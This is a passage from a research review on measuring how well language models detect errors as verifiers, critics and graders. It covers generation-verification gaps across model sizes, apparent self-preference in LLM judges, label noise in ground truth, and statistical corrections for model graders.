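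In this grid, the gap between the error detection rates of GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B narrowed as the generators became stronger, so the effects of generator and verifier are not additive. Testing verifiers on a fixed set of weak models' answers would therefore exaggerate how much a better verifier helps with strong models' answers.

Song and colleagues paired generators and verifiers from the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families in a smaller grid and measured the generation-verification gap for each pair. For a given generator, the gap grew with the verifier's training compute. This is clean evidence that larger models verify better, because the verifiers all judged the same answers. For a given verifier, the gap shrank as the generator's training compute grew, which they attributed to errors that are harder to detect. The evidence for that explanation is weaker, since the gap also depends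 on the generator's accuracy. They also warned that a smaller model checking a larger one does not always produce a positive gap.

In a similar grid from the 2022 study, Saunders and colleagues had critics of each size criticise summaries by generators of each size, and labelers judged whether the critiques were helpful. Larger models were better critics, and their summaries were harder to criticise. The first effect was stronger (*b* > *g* in the notation above), so models became better at criticising their own summaries as they grew.

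Saunders and colleagues plotted this grid only for summaries in which labelers had found a flaw. If labelers miss more of the subtle flaws in large models' summaries, the flaws they do find are easier to spot, and large models' self-critique looks better than it is. The researchers therefore also reported self-critique on all summaries. This put larger models at a disadvantage, because more of their summaries had no flaws for a critic to find. The share of helpful critiques still rose with model size, which makes the result much more convincing.

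The trend was less clear on the synthetic tasks. For those tasks, each discriminator had trained on answers from a model of its own size, so it had practised on the kind of error it would later judge. Testing the discriminators on errors from models of other sizes could show how much that practice helped.

These problems affect the CD gap less at any one model size, because the discriminator and the critic choose between answers from the same generator. But they can still affect its trend across sizes. If errors become subtle in a way that makes them harder to describe than to detect, the gap can grow without any decline in critiquing skill.

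### The errors that remain

A verifier's error detection rate can fall even as the output gets safer, because the rate is measured only on wrong answers and a better generator produces fewer of them. Suppose that, whichever model wrote the answer, a verifier catches 80% of careless slips and 20% of subtle errors, and accepts 90% of correct answers.

| Illustration, 100 answers | Small generator | Large generator |
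|---|---|---|
| Slips | 30 | 3 |
| Subtle errors | 10 | 9 |
| Error detection rate | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Slips that the verifier accepts | 6 | 0.6 |
| Subtle errors that the verifier accepts | 8 | 7.2 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 21% | 9% |

The detection rate falls by almost half, although the verifier's skill with each kind of error is the same. Fewer wrong answers get through, but nearly all of the reduction is in slips, and the number of undetected subtle errors barely changes. If the subtle errors are the dangerous ones, as they may be in code or in advice that people cannot easily check, the large generator is hardly safer. A report should therefore give the number of undetected errors per 100 answers as well as the detection rate, and break both down by type of error where it can.

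Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every generator got wrong at least once, which limits one form of this selection. A strong generator may still contribute one wrong answer to a problem where a weak one contributes four, so harder problems can count for more in the strong generator's average. This probably matters little in their data, since error detection showed no clear trend with difficulty. Using a common set of problems does not equalise the types of error, nor should it, because the change in type is part of what they wanted to measure.

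### Harder errors or favouritism

A model may accept its own wrong answers because they are hard to spot or because it favours its own work. Lu and colleagues compared how models judged their own solutions, those of other models in the same family, and those of other families. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family than weaker models did, but slightly fewer from other families. Verifier gain was smallest when models judged themselves and potentially largest when they judged other families. They concluded that verifiers are biased towards accepting wrong solutions that resemble their own.

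The grid in the illustration has no such bias but would produce much the same contrast. The large verifier detects 50% of its own errors and an average of 72.5% of the other two models' errors. The small verifier also detects 50% of its own errors but only 27.5% of the others'. The large model appears biased towards its own answers and the small one against its own, because the other models are weaker generators than the large model and stronger generators than the small one.

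Pairs of models offer a way around this. Let *D*_AB be the rate at which model A detects model B's errors. Then

self-effect = (*D*_AA + *D*_BB − *D*_AB − *D*_BA)/2.

Each model appears twice as judge and twice as author, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign in each role, so general differences in strength cancel if they are additive. For the small and large models in the illustration, the result is (0.50 + 0.50 − 0.20 − 0.80)/2 = 0. If both models detected only 40% of their own errors, the result would be −0.10.

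Even this contrast can make ignorance look like favouritism, because a model's own errors fall on questions it could not solve, at least on that attempt. Suppose two equally accurate models each catch 80% of errors on questions they can solve and 30% on questions they cannot. Each then catches 30% of its own errors. If half of each model's errors are on questions the other can solve, each catches 55% of the other's errors. The self-effect is −0.25, although who wrote an answer has no effect on either model's judgments. Restricting the comparison to questions that both models got wrong would bring the self-effect to zero.

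*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) applies a control of this kind to judges that choose between two answers. The test replaces the judge's own wrong answer with a wrong answer from another model and checks whether the judge's preferences change. In reproductions of four well-known studies, the judge's uncertainty on hard questions accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. Half of the reported self-preference values lost statistical significance, though some evidence of bias remained.

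Lu and colleagues also have evidence that does not involve self-judging. They used numerical representations of the text to measure how similar two models' solutions were, and compared this with how the models judged each other. Among 108 pairs from different families, verifiers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own, and verifier gain was lower. A second measure of similarity, based on how probable one model finds the other's text, showed the same pattern.

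This fits the idea that similar models share blind spots. But strong models may write similar solutions because they more often solve the problem correctly, and their errors are harder to detect. Controlling for the general strength of each solver and verifier, or measuring similarity only on wrong solutions, would separate these explanations better than a simple correlation.

Models from different families do not make fully independent mistakes. In *The Future of Facts*, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same false statement about a basketball score 17.2% of the time, 2.3 times as often as they would if their mistakes were unrelated. For share prices, the rate was 3.0%, or 3.3 times the rate expected by chance. Some of this overlap may come from facts that are hard for any model, but a second model from another family still catches fewer of the first model's errors than their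 separate error rates suggest.

Self-judging can also understate the checking ability of a model that already checks its work as it writes. Lu and colleagues searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Errors that survive such a check are likely to be ones that the model's checking misses, so a second round has less to catch. The gain from self-judging is then small, and it leaves out the earlier checking that already raised the generator's score.

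### Authorship without a writing style

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the comparison by having ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, choose from a pool of 200 one-sentence story ingredients. Each model selected the 20 it judged most useful for a story, and did this 30 times. All ten models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, such as originality and coherence, without being told which model had made each one.

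Seven of the ten judges rated their own selections higher on average than the other judges' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest difference, at 1.09 points, but most of the other judges also rated its selections highly. Chae and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that adjusted for how strict each judge was and how good each selector was. In that model, self-preference was 0.18 points with all ten judges and 0.003 points after excluding two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

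The result depends heavily on leaving out those two judges. However, when the researchers kept all ten and let self-preference vary by judge, they again found no significant overall effect. The judges differed considerably, so an average near zero may hide opposite biases in individual models. The selections also contained no text written by the models, so the result doesn't show whether judges favour their own style in ordinary writing.

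In a second experiment, the researchers told the judge that a selection was "your own selection" or came from "another language model", sometimes truthfully and sometimes not. Judges rated their own selections 4.92 on average when the label said they were the judge's own and 4.50 when it said they were another model's. For selections that other models had made, the averages were 4.91 and 4.48. Changing the label changed the rating by about 0.4 points, while the true author made almost no difference. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports a related pattern: attributing an output to the judge raised its rating mainly when the judge had written it.

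A phrase like "check your previous answer" in a verifier's prompt may therefore lower the measured error detection rate even when the answers are the same. Researchers comparing self-judging with judging others' answers should use the same neutral wording for both.

### The same error in another turn

Chat models receive text in marked turns, some belonging to the user and some to the model. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same wrong answer either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, and then let the model continue. The score was the share of cases in which the model went on to reach the right answer. The *blind spot* is

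1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn)/(accuracy with the error in the user's turn).

The blind spot is zero if it makes no difference whose turn contains the error, and one if the model never recovers from errors in its own turn. It averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. The errors ranged from incorrect answers on trivial questions to real mistakes other models made in maths problems. Reasoning models had a small or negative blind spot.

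Adding "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average. For Qwen3-14B with its thinking mode off, accuracy rose from 11.7% to 86.8%, slightly above the 84.3% it reached with thinking on. These models had the knowledge to fix many of the errors they had left uncorrected. But every test item contained an error, so the experiment does not show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

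The blind spot also differs from favouritism towards a model's own reasoning, because the tested model had not written the error in either condition. Tsui limits the conclusion to the role the text plays in the conversation, because the text's role and position changed together. In the grids described above, verifiers received a finished answer and a request to judge it, which is closer to the user's turn. The blind spot should therefore affect those results less than it affects a test of whether a model corrects itself while continuing its own answer.

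Where the answers are placed can distort a trend across model sizes, even if the placement is the same for every model. If a study tests self-correction within a single reply, and only its larger models have reasoning training, the score may jump because of the training and not the size. Testing both placements at each size will reveal this problem.

### Planted and natural errors

Natural errors are the ones that matter for oversight, but nobody knows how many of them a set of answers contains. In the 2022 study, labelers found flaws in 54% of the model-written summaries without help and in 78% with model-written critiques. Neither figure is a detection rate, because the number of flawed summaries is unknown and some of the extra critiques might have been wrong.

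Saunders and colleagues dealt with this by planting flaws. The people who wrote misleading summaries also wrote a critique exposing the flaw in each one. The same writers later checked whether other labelers had found the planted flaw, and judged whether the labelers' other critiques were valid. The share of valid critiques was about the same with help (71%) as without (73%), so the help had not simply led labelers to accept bad objections.

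However, using planted flaws may make the measured CD gap too small. An author who plants a flaw can describe it, so the set contains no flaws that are easy to sense but hard to put into words, and those are the flaws on which a discriminator would beat a critic. Planted flaws may still be harder to find than natural ones, because these authors set out to hide them.

The difference can be very large when the errors are the model's own. Tsui showed models, in a user's message, errors that they had themselves made and left uncorrected, and the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. Phan and colleagues likewise observed silent recoveries often with planted errors but rarely in ordinary runs.

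Tests with planted errors still have some value despite these figures. A planted error often lands in a problem the model could have solved, so these tests show whether the model uses what it knows. Testing a model on its own errors, which come from problems it has already failed, shows how much checking adds when the model may lack the needed knowledge. Tsui treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower limit on the errors a model had the knowledge to catch.

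Natural errors made by other models are a useful compromise. A program can identify them on questions with known answers, and every verifier can judge the same ones. If a series of verifiers ranks in the same order on planted and natural errors, a study can compare verifiers using planted errors alone, which are easier to produce. It still can't use them to estimate how many errors will go undetected in use.

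### The dispute over factual gaps

The choice of wrong answers may also explain why two studies found different generation-verification gaps on factual questions. Song and colleagues found almost no gap on trivia questions, while *The Future of Facts* reports clear gaps on records of past events. But the studies differ in nearly every part of their design.

| | Song and colleagues | *The Future of Facts*, public records |
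|---|---|---|
| Questions | 3,610 trivia questions | Share prices, basketball scores, lottery numbers |
| Answers to judge | The model's own samples | The true value and an altered one |
| Models | Qwen-2 base models | GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 families |
| Measure | Gain in accuracy from filtering | Balanced accuracy minus generation accuracy |

Qwen-2 1.5B, 7B and 72B answered 14%, 29% and 41% of the trivia questions correctly. Filtering changed these accuracies by less than one percentage point. Song and colleagues argued that a model either has learned a fact or has not, so rechecking its answers adds little.

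*The Future of Facts* proposes a different explanation, that the models had seen the facts often enough for both abilities to converge. This is hard to reconcile with the accuracies, since a model that gets 59% of the questions wrong has not mastered them all. The explanation could still hold if nearly every question tested a fact that the model either knew well or could neither state nor recognise. But the same paper finds that models learn to verify a fact before they can produce it, so at least some questions should fall in between.

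The choice of candidate answers offers a simpler explanation. *The Future of Facts* altered share prices by up to 2%, basketball scores by up to ten points and two of the five main lottery numbers by up to 20. The model has no particular tendency to produce these altered values. A model's own wrong answer, by contrast, was probable enough for the model to generate, and it may be just as probable when the model judges it.

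Two experiments in the same paper show how much the choice of answers to judge affects the result. In the first, models learned one answer to a question about invented facts and were then trained on a new answer to the same question. Afterwards they gave the new answer but accepted both. They looked like poor verifiers when tested on the old answer, though they would have looked like good ones if tested on a random false answer.

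The second used the weekly American song chart. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models rejected a wrong song less often if it had held the same chart position in a nearby week than if it was a random song from the top ten. The difference was largest for songs from the week just before or after. Jiang and colleagues had found a similar effect in older models, whose advantage in judging trivia grew sharply when easier wrong answers replaced the models' own.

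The earlier calculation for GPT 5.4 on basketball games shows that both findings could hold for the same model. Best-of-2 would raise its accuracy from 0.50 to 0.67 if it rejected its own wrong scores as often as altered ones. If it still accepted 80% of correct scores but rejected only 30% of its own wrong ones, *J* would be 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10, and accuracy would rise only to 0.525. The 30% is invented, but the example shows that a model can judge altered values well and still gain almost nothing from judging its own answers.

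Lu and colleagues' results support part of Song and colleagues' view. Verifier gains were lower on knowledge questions than on maths and logic in all three settings, including when the wrong answers came from other model families, so models judging their own answers is not the whole reason for small gains on facts. But another model's wrong answers were also plausible to some model, and they may be more like the verifier's own mistakes than like a randomly altered number.

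The disagreement most likely comes mainly from the difference in candidates, but the other differences in the table could contribute, and no experiment has yet varied the candidates alone. *The Future of Facts* defines a measure for a model's own answers but does not test best-of-N. A direct test would ask one model about one set of facts and have it judge three kinds of wrong answer to each question: its own, another model's and an altered value. If the model were much worse at detecting its own errors than altered values, the two findings would be compatible. If it detected both well and filtering still brought no gain, the more likely cause would be that the model gives the same answer every time, which leaves the verifier nothing to choose between.

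## Errors in the labels that serve as ground truth

Every rate and gap so far depends on labels for which answers are right. When a label is wrong, a verifier's correct verdict counts as an error, and a verdict that repeats the label's mistake counts as correct. Label errors can also create a trend across model sizes, even if the error rate is the same at every size.

### What the 2022 labelers missed

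Saunders and colleagues counted a summary as flawless if the labeler wrote no critique of it, so an overlooked flaw could produce a wrong label. The instructions asked labelers to take enough time to find every possible flaw at least 90% of the time, but an experiment with model-written critiques suggests that they often missed flaws. When labelers had these critiques to help them, the share of the best model's summaries in which they found flaws rose from 54% to 78%, and the average rating of those summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

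The planted flaws are firmer evidence because the people who planted them knew what was wrong. Labelers found these flaws 27 ± 5% of the time without help and 45 ± 5% with help, where ± is one standard error. The difference is about 2.5 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Even with help, labelers missed more than half of the flaws.

The labels behind the GD, GC and CD gaps were probably better than this, because writers had deliberately made the planted flaws in this experiment hard to find and its passages were longer than those used for training. But nobody knows how much better the labels were.

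Labelers also disagreed with each other. When they compared two answers or two critiques, they agreed about 75% of the time. If every comparison has a right result and labelers make independent mistakes at the same rate, 75% agreement means that each labeler is wrong about 15% of the time. These mistakes pull win rates towards 50%, so a true win rate of 62% would be measured as about 58.5%.

### A false decline from constant noise

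Suppose a critic is perfect: it objects to every wrong answer and to no right one. Random mistakes have flipped 5% of the labels. If the true error rate is *e*, the answers labelled wrong include 0.95*e* real errors and 0.05(1 − *e*) right answers with a wrong label. The critic objects only to the real errors, so its apparent error detection rate is

0.95*e* / (0.95*e* + 0.05(1 − *e*)).

| Illustration, 1,000 answers, 5% of labels flipped | *e* = 50% | *e* = 10% | *e* = 2% |
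|---|---|---|---|
| Real errors labelled wrong | 475 | 95 | 19 |
| Right answers labelled wrong | 25 | 45 | 49 |
| Apparent error detection rate of a perfect critic | 95% | 68% | 28% |
| Apparent *J* of a perfect critic | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.28 |

A researcher who tested three model sizes with these error rates would measure a sharp drop in detection as the models improved, even though the critic never made a mistake. Better models produce fewer real errors, but the number of right answers mislabelled as wrong stays about the same or grows, so they make up a larger share of the answers labelled wrong.

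A label error rate of 5% is realistic. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, reported problems with about 5% of the questions in GSM8K, the grade-school maths set used in several of the studies above. Frontier models scored about 95% on it at the time, so flawed questions were about as common as the models' recorded errors.

Label errors distort best-of-2 gaps less. Random flips turn an accuracy of *p* into 0.9*p* + 0.05, both for single answers and for the answers a judge keeps, so the measured gap is 0.9 times the true one at every *p*. However, the false decline returns if the researcher divides this gap by a perfect judge's gap calculated from the same noisy labels. Much of the apparent difference between answers is then noise, which no judge could use. For the perfect critic, the ratio falls from 0.90 to 0.67 and 0.28, just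 as *J* does.

A wrong answer key affects every answer to its question, whereas a labelling slip affects only one. If none of the answers matches the bad key, they all count as wrong. Neither the judge being tested nor the perfect judge it is compared with can then gain anything on that question, so the ratio of the two gaps does not change. Bad keys still lower the measured error detection rate. With 5% bad keys, a perfect critic appears to detect 95%, 69% and 29% of errors at the three error rates. Drawing several answers per question therefore protects the ratio against bad keys, but not against slips in labelling individual answers.

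### Noise that changes with the model

People probably overlook more flaws in better answers. The labelers in the 2022 study judged under 15% of the worst model's summaries flawless and over 30% of the best model's. Either the best model, which was larger, made fewer mistakes or the labelers missed more of them. Suppose that 90% of both models' summaries were flawed, and that labelers noticed something wrong with 95% of the small model's flawed summaries and 77% of the large model's. They would then judge 14.5% of the small model's summaries and 30.7% of the large model's flawless, close to the reported shares, even though both models wrote flawed summaries equally often. This is an extreme case, and larger models very likely wrote better summaries, but we can't tell from these shares alone how much better.

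Uneven noise is a particular problem for the CD gap. A discriminator trained on human labels learns which answers people object to. A critic may lose credit for pointing out a flaw that the labelers missed. In the next illustration, labelers notice only obvious flaws, the discriminator detects exactly those, and the critic finds every flaw.

| Illustration, 100 answers | Small generator | Large generator |
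|---|---|---|
| Answers with obvious flaws | 40 | 10 |
| Answers with only subtle flaws | 5 | 15 |
| Flawless answers | 55 | 75 |
| Measured *J* of the discriminator | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Measured *J* of the critic | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| True *J* of the discriminator | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| True *J* of the critic | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The critic is actually ahead, and by much more with the large generator, but the labels show the discriminator ahead with a lead that doubles. Something similar could happen in the 2022 procedure, because the person who rates a critique may accept a flaw that the person who rates the kept answer overlooks. Saunders and colleagues called missed flaws a large caveat to their results on summaries, especially if labelers miss them systematically. This objection applies to the positive CD gap on summaries but not to the positive gap on 3-SAT, where a program checked the answers.

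Giving labelers a critic's help makes the labels more complete, but it favours that critic. Suppose there are 100 flawed answers. Labelers working alone notice 60 of them, and a critic independently finds 50. With the critic's help, the labelers mark the 60 and the 20 others the critic found. The critic found 50 of these 80, so its apparent detection rate is 62.5%. An equally good second critic that independently finds 50 of the 100 would find about 40 of the 80 and score 50%.

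Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this effect in a preregistered experiment. Crowdworkers assigned themes to 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about health and vaccines. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. Some groups worked without help, and others saw suggestions from GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers then scored each model against the human labels using F1, which combines the share of the model's labels that match the human labels with the share of the human labels that the model found.

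GPT-4's average score was 0.47 against labels from people working alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's scores were 0.44 and 0.79. Checking agreement between labelers would not have caught this problem, because the assisted labels also looked more reliable. The share of GPT-4's suggestions that all five people endorsed rose from 8% without help to between 28% and 38% with it.

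This task was subjective and the labelers were not experts, so the effect may be smaller when a critique points to something a reader can check. The 2022 data on assistance also involved some help of this kind. In the assisted condition, labelers took most of their critiques from the model's and edited only 15.3% of them. A study that needs assisted labels can use a critic it does not test, or all the critics it does test, so that no critic's own flaws are over-represented.

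### Habits that a discriminator can learn

Saunders and colleagues suggested that a discriminator might recognise who wrote an answer. It could also learn the habits of the labelers who judge answers, some of whom will be stricter than others. The discriminator does not see who will judge an answer, so it can predict a strict labeler only if the text contains a clue, such as a kind of passage that labeler often handles. This would help it more in predicting verdicts on answers to different questions than in best-of-2, where a strict labeler would tend to mark down both answers.

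If labelers and the discriminator both favor certain kinds of answers, the resulting error is harder to remove. Suppose that half of the answers are short, and labelers mark a flaw in 60% of short answers and 40% of long ones, although the two kinds are equally good. A discriminator that relies only on a preference for long answers has a *J* of 0.2 and a best-of-2 gap of 0.05. The critic gains nothing from the same pattern, since no one should accept shortness alone as a flaw. This produces a CD gap of 0.05 even though the model has no knowledge of flaws that it fails to state. If larger discriminators pick up such patterns better, the gap also grows with scale.

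Removing the effect of length from the discriminator's scores does not show whether the CD gap comes from the labelers' habits. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tried this correction on SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human quality scores. Length correlated with the human scores at 0.79, and removing the judge's preference for it cut the judge's success at picking the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43. Longer summaries may really be better in that set, or the people who scored them may share the judge's preference for length. The scores alone cannot distinguish these explanations. A more informative test is to have a second group of labelers, with different training and instructions, judge the same answers. If the CD gap comes from the first group's habits, it should shrink when measured against the second group's labels.

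### Right answers with faulty reasoning

Researchers who test models on questions with known answers usually label a whole solution by its final answer. But a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. In the experiments by Phan and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 models gave the right final answer more than half the time even though a planted arithmetic error remained uncorrected in the text before it. If the final answer is the only label, a valid critique that points out the error counts as a false alarm.

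Suppose 60 of 100 solutions are sound, 10 reach the right answer through a real mistake, and 30 end in a wrong answer. A critic that objects to every real flaw rejects 40 solutions. If the labels come from final answers, its *J* is 60/70 = 0.86. A discriminator that solves each problem correctly and compares only the final answers has a *J* of 1. The difference looks like a CD gap, even though the critic caught every real flaw. Final-answer labels can also inflate a critic's score, since a critic that rejects a wrong answer for an invented reason gets full credit for the verdict.

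Conversely, a final answer can be wrong even when the physics is right. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that asks for the sum of three symmetry factors. In all four attempts, GPT-5.6-Sol found the correct factors, 48, 16 and 128, but then added their reciprocals. A critic looking for a false step in the physics would find none.

A study should state which kind of error its labels record, and score verdicts and critiques against that kind. Labelling individual steps avoids much of the ambiguity but takes far more work. Pandit and colleagues needed mathematicians to check 1,860 steps to label 200 solutions.

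### Programs, known flaws and experts

An exact checker removes labeler noise, and this worked well on the four synthetic tasks of 2022 because their rules were simple. On harder tasks, the checker can be wrong. The automatic grader for PHYBench, a physics benchmark, gave no credit for a rope tension of *P*/(3√6) because its key had the equivalent √6*P*/18. Checkers can also be too lenient. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites work on SWE-Bench, which tests whether models can fix real software problems, in which extra tests exposed incorrect fixes that the benchmark had accepted. A checker that is too strict labels some correct answers as errors, as in the calculation above. One that is too lenient labels some real errors as correct, so a critic that finds them appears to raise false alarms.

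Another approach is to create test items whose correct labels are known in advance. *The Future of Facts* uses facts that the researchers invented, so the answers are known. Similarly, researchers who plant a flaw know where it is. These items are less realistic, however, and planted flaws may make the measured CD gap too small.

Using several labelers per answer reduces errors if their mistakes are independent. When each labeler errs 5% of the time, a majority vote of five is wrong only about 0.1% of the time, but the labels cost five times as much. Adding labelers does not help catch a flaw that all of them tend to overlook.

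For such flaws, adding more labelers is not enough; the labelers have to know more. Saunders and colleagues proposed creating this difference in knowledge on purpose: more knowledgeable people supply the ground truth, and less knowledgeable people, with a critic's help, act as the human evaluators. The difference can come from expertise or from the time each group is given. This remedy is closer than the others to the situation that scalable oversight is meant for, but it works only on tasks that experts can judge reliably.

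### Reviewing disputed labels

Experts are expensive, so most audits have them review only the answers where a model disagrees with the answer key. Vendrow and colleagues did this for fifteen older benchmarks, from simple arithmetic to reading comprehension. They gave each question to several frontier models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong keys and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete.

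On most of the benchmarks, more than half of the models' recorded failures were label noise, but others were real. Most models, for example, failed a short question about whether a pen or a cup of coffee "got full of ink". The last few percent of errors on an old benchmark are therefore not all noise, and a verifier study can still use them after cleaning. Cleaning makes the test smaller, though, since the audit found problems with up to 30% of the questions on some of the reading comprehension sets.

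Harder benchmarks can be much worse. Ansari and colleagues had physicists review apparent errors by GPT-5.6-Sol on six physics benchmarks.

| Cause of the apparent error | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed question or wrong key | 194 | 63% |
| Grader rejected a right answer | 95 | 31% |
| Model was wrong | 19 | 6% |

A test that used these 308 answers as known errors would have measured almost nothing but the quality of the labels. A perfect verifier could have had an error detection rate as low as 6%, depending on how it treated questions with no definite answer.

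The audit also shows how reviewing only disagreements can distort scores. On HLE-Physics, the physics part of the test Humanity's Last Exam, the physicists reviewed 98 of the 202 questions. GPT-5.6-Sol had failed every attempt at these 98 in a separate set of runs. The physicists removed 86 as flawed, and the model's average score rose from 47% to 79%. But removing any 86 questions on which a model scores zero would raise an average of 47% to 82%. Flawed questions that the model had "passed", perhaps by giving the same wrong answer as the key, stayed in the test.

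Selection is unlikely to explain the whole rise. On CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 condensed matter problems, the physicists reviewed every question regardless of how the model had done. They repaired 29 and removed one, and the score still rose from 61% to 87%, so the flaws had hidden real ability. The HLE-Physics figure is a less reliable measure of how much ability they hid. Because the experts saw questions selected by GPT-5.6-Sol's failures, the figure also doesn't allow a fair comparison between it and other models.

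In a verifier study, this kind of review misses the errors that the verifier shares with the labels. Suppose a verifier judges 80% of answers correctly and 5% of the labels are wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the verifier agrees with 77% of the labels, and correcting every disputed label brings its measured accuracy to 81%, close to the true 80%. If all the wrong labels fall on answers that the verifier also misjudges, it agrees with 85% of the labels, and the experts can review every dispute without finding a wrong label.

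The remedy is to review a random sample of undisputed labels too. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), an audit of a test in which models identify the meaning of a word in context, recommends this as an extension of its own method. It also recommends a second review in which the experts do not see what the models flagged, to measure how much the flags influenced the first review. Few audits take these steps. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected set of questions about long documents, drew its corrections from questions that one system had answered confidently and got wrong, and acknowledges that the overall error rate is therefore unknown.

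Selecting difficult questions has a similar effect, because a question with a wrong key looks very difficult. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that mislabelled images accounted for 42% to 48% of the errors made by the five most accurate models on an image benchmark built from hard cases. A researcher who sorts questions by pass rate should expect wrong keys to collect in the hardest group, and check the keys in that group before concluding that verifiers fail there.

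### Model graders and their correction

Many studies now leave the grading to another model. The risk is small when the grader only has to match an answer to a known one, as in *The Future of Facts*, which used a Gemini model for this although it also tested Gemini models. It is larger when the grader has to decide for itself whether an answer is right, because the grader is then a verifier with its own *t* and *f*. If the true accuracy is *p*, it will accept a share

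*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f* = *f* + *pJ*

of the answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work through a grader with *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.3, which overstates accuracies below 75% and understates those above. A model that improves from 50% to 90% appears to go from 60% to 84%.

Solving for *p* gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, named after the researchers who in 1978 used it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

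*p* = (share accepted − *f*)/*J*.

For a GD gap, *f* cancels in the subtraction, so correcting the measured gap only requires dividing it by the grader's *J*. The rates *t* and *f* must be estimated from a calibration set of answers that people have also labelled. Under Lee and colleagues' variance formula, 100 right and 100 wrong calibration answers leave a corrected accuracy of 50% uncertain by about 9 points either way for this grader, however many answers it marks. The uncertainty grows as *J* shrinks, because the formula divides by *J*.

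The correction also requires *t* and *f* to be the same for every model under test. Lee and colleagues showed that the correction stays unbiased when the mix of right and wrong answers changes, provided the grader's verdict depends only on whether an answer is right. That condition is doubtful in a study that compares models of different scales, because Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers detect fewer of the errors made by stronger generators.

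In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested what happens when the condition fails. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions with known answers, and two larger models graded them. By the known answers, Gemma 3 was more accurate by 0.048.

| Gemma 3 minus Qwen 2.5 | Mistral Large as grader | Gemma 4 31B as grader |
|---|---|---|
| True difference in accuracy | +0.048 | +0.048 |
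| Uncorrected grades | −0.127 | −0.115 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one calibration set for both models | −0.330 | −0.218 |
| Rogan–Gladen, a calibration set for each model | −0.002 | −0.066 |
| PPI++, a calibration set for each model | +0.149 | +0.137 |
| Grader's *J* on Gemma 3's answers | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Grader's *J* on Qwen 2.5's answers | 0.38 | 0.53 |

The uncorrected grades put the wrong model ahead, and the correction with shared rates multiplied that false lead by 2.6 with Mistral Large as grader and by 1.9 with Gemma 4 31B. All four 95% intervals excluded zero. With separate rates, the intervals included zero but were wide, running from about −0.64 to +0.35 or beyond. PPI++ starts from the human labels and adjusts them using the model's grades, giving the grades less weight when they are less informative. Its estimate favored the correct model but overstated the difference.

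Fiedler recommends reporting the grader's *J* for each model and the difference between these values, both with intervals. A large difference is a reason not to use shared rates, but shared rates can still mislead when the difference is small. On maths questions, the intervals for the difference included zero, yet correcting with shared rates still gave Qwen 2.5 a clear lead when the models were practically equal. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also allows the grader's rates to vary between groups of answers. This suits a scale study that groups answers by difficulty, but each group needs enough labels to estimate its rates.

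A grader weaker than the models it grades can reverse their order. Suppose a grader is right on 80% of a set of yes/no questions, one model is right on those and another 5% of the set, and a better model is right on those and another 10%. On the questions the grader gets wrong, it marks correct answers as wrong and wrong answers as correct. The first model therefore scores 95% and the better one 90%. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that this reversal always happens on yes/no questions when each model is right wherever the grader is right.

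They also proved that if the grader is no more accurate than the model it grades, no unbiased method of correcting the grader's errors can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. Model graders therefore help least with the largest models in a scaling study, which matter most for predicting how later models will perform.

Correction fails when the grader shares the discriminator's mistakes. Suppose the judge from the first worked example, with *t* = 0.8, *f* = 0.3 and *p* = 0.6, both picks the better of two answers and grades the result, giving each answer the same verdict both times. It accepts 60% of single answers. It rejects both answers 16% of the time and otherwise accepts the one it keeps, so the measured accuracy after selection is 84%. The measured GD gap is 0.84 − 0.60 = 0.24, the value for a perfect judge, but the true gap is 0.12. The Rogan–Gladen correction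 then gives an impossible accuracy of (0.84 − 0.3)/0.5 = 108%.

The impossible result arises because *t* and *f* describe how the grader treats average answers, but the discriminator has selected answers that this grader tends to mark correct. If the grader were related to the discriminator rather than identical to it, the corrected figure could stay below 100% and look reasonable. To detect the problem, people have to label random samples of both the kept answers and the single answers for each model size.

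## Prompts, thresholds and effort

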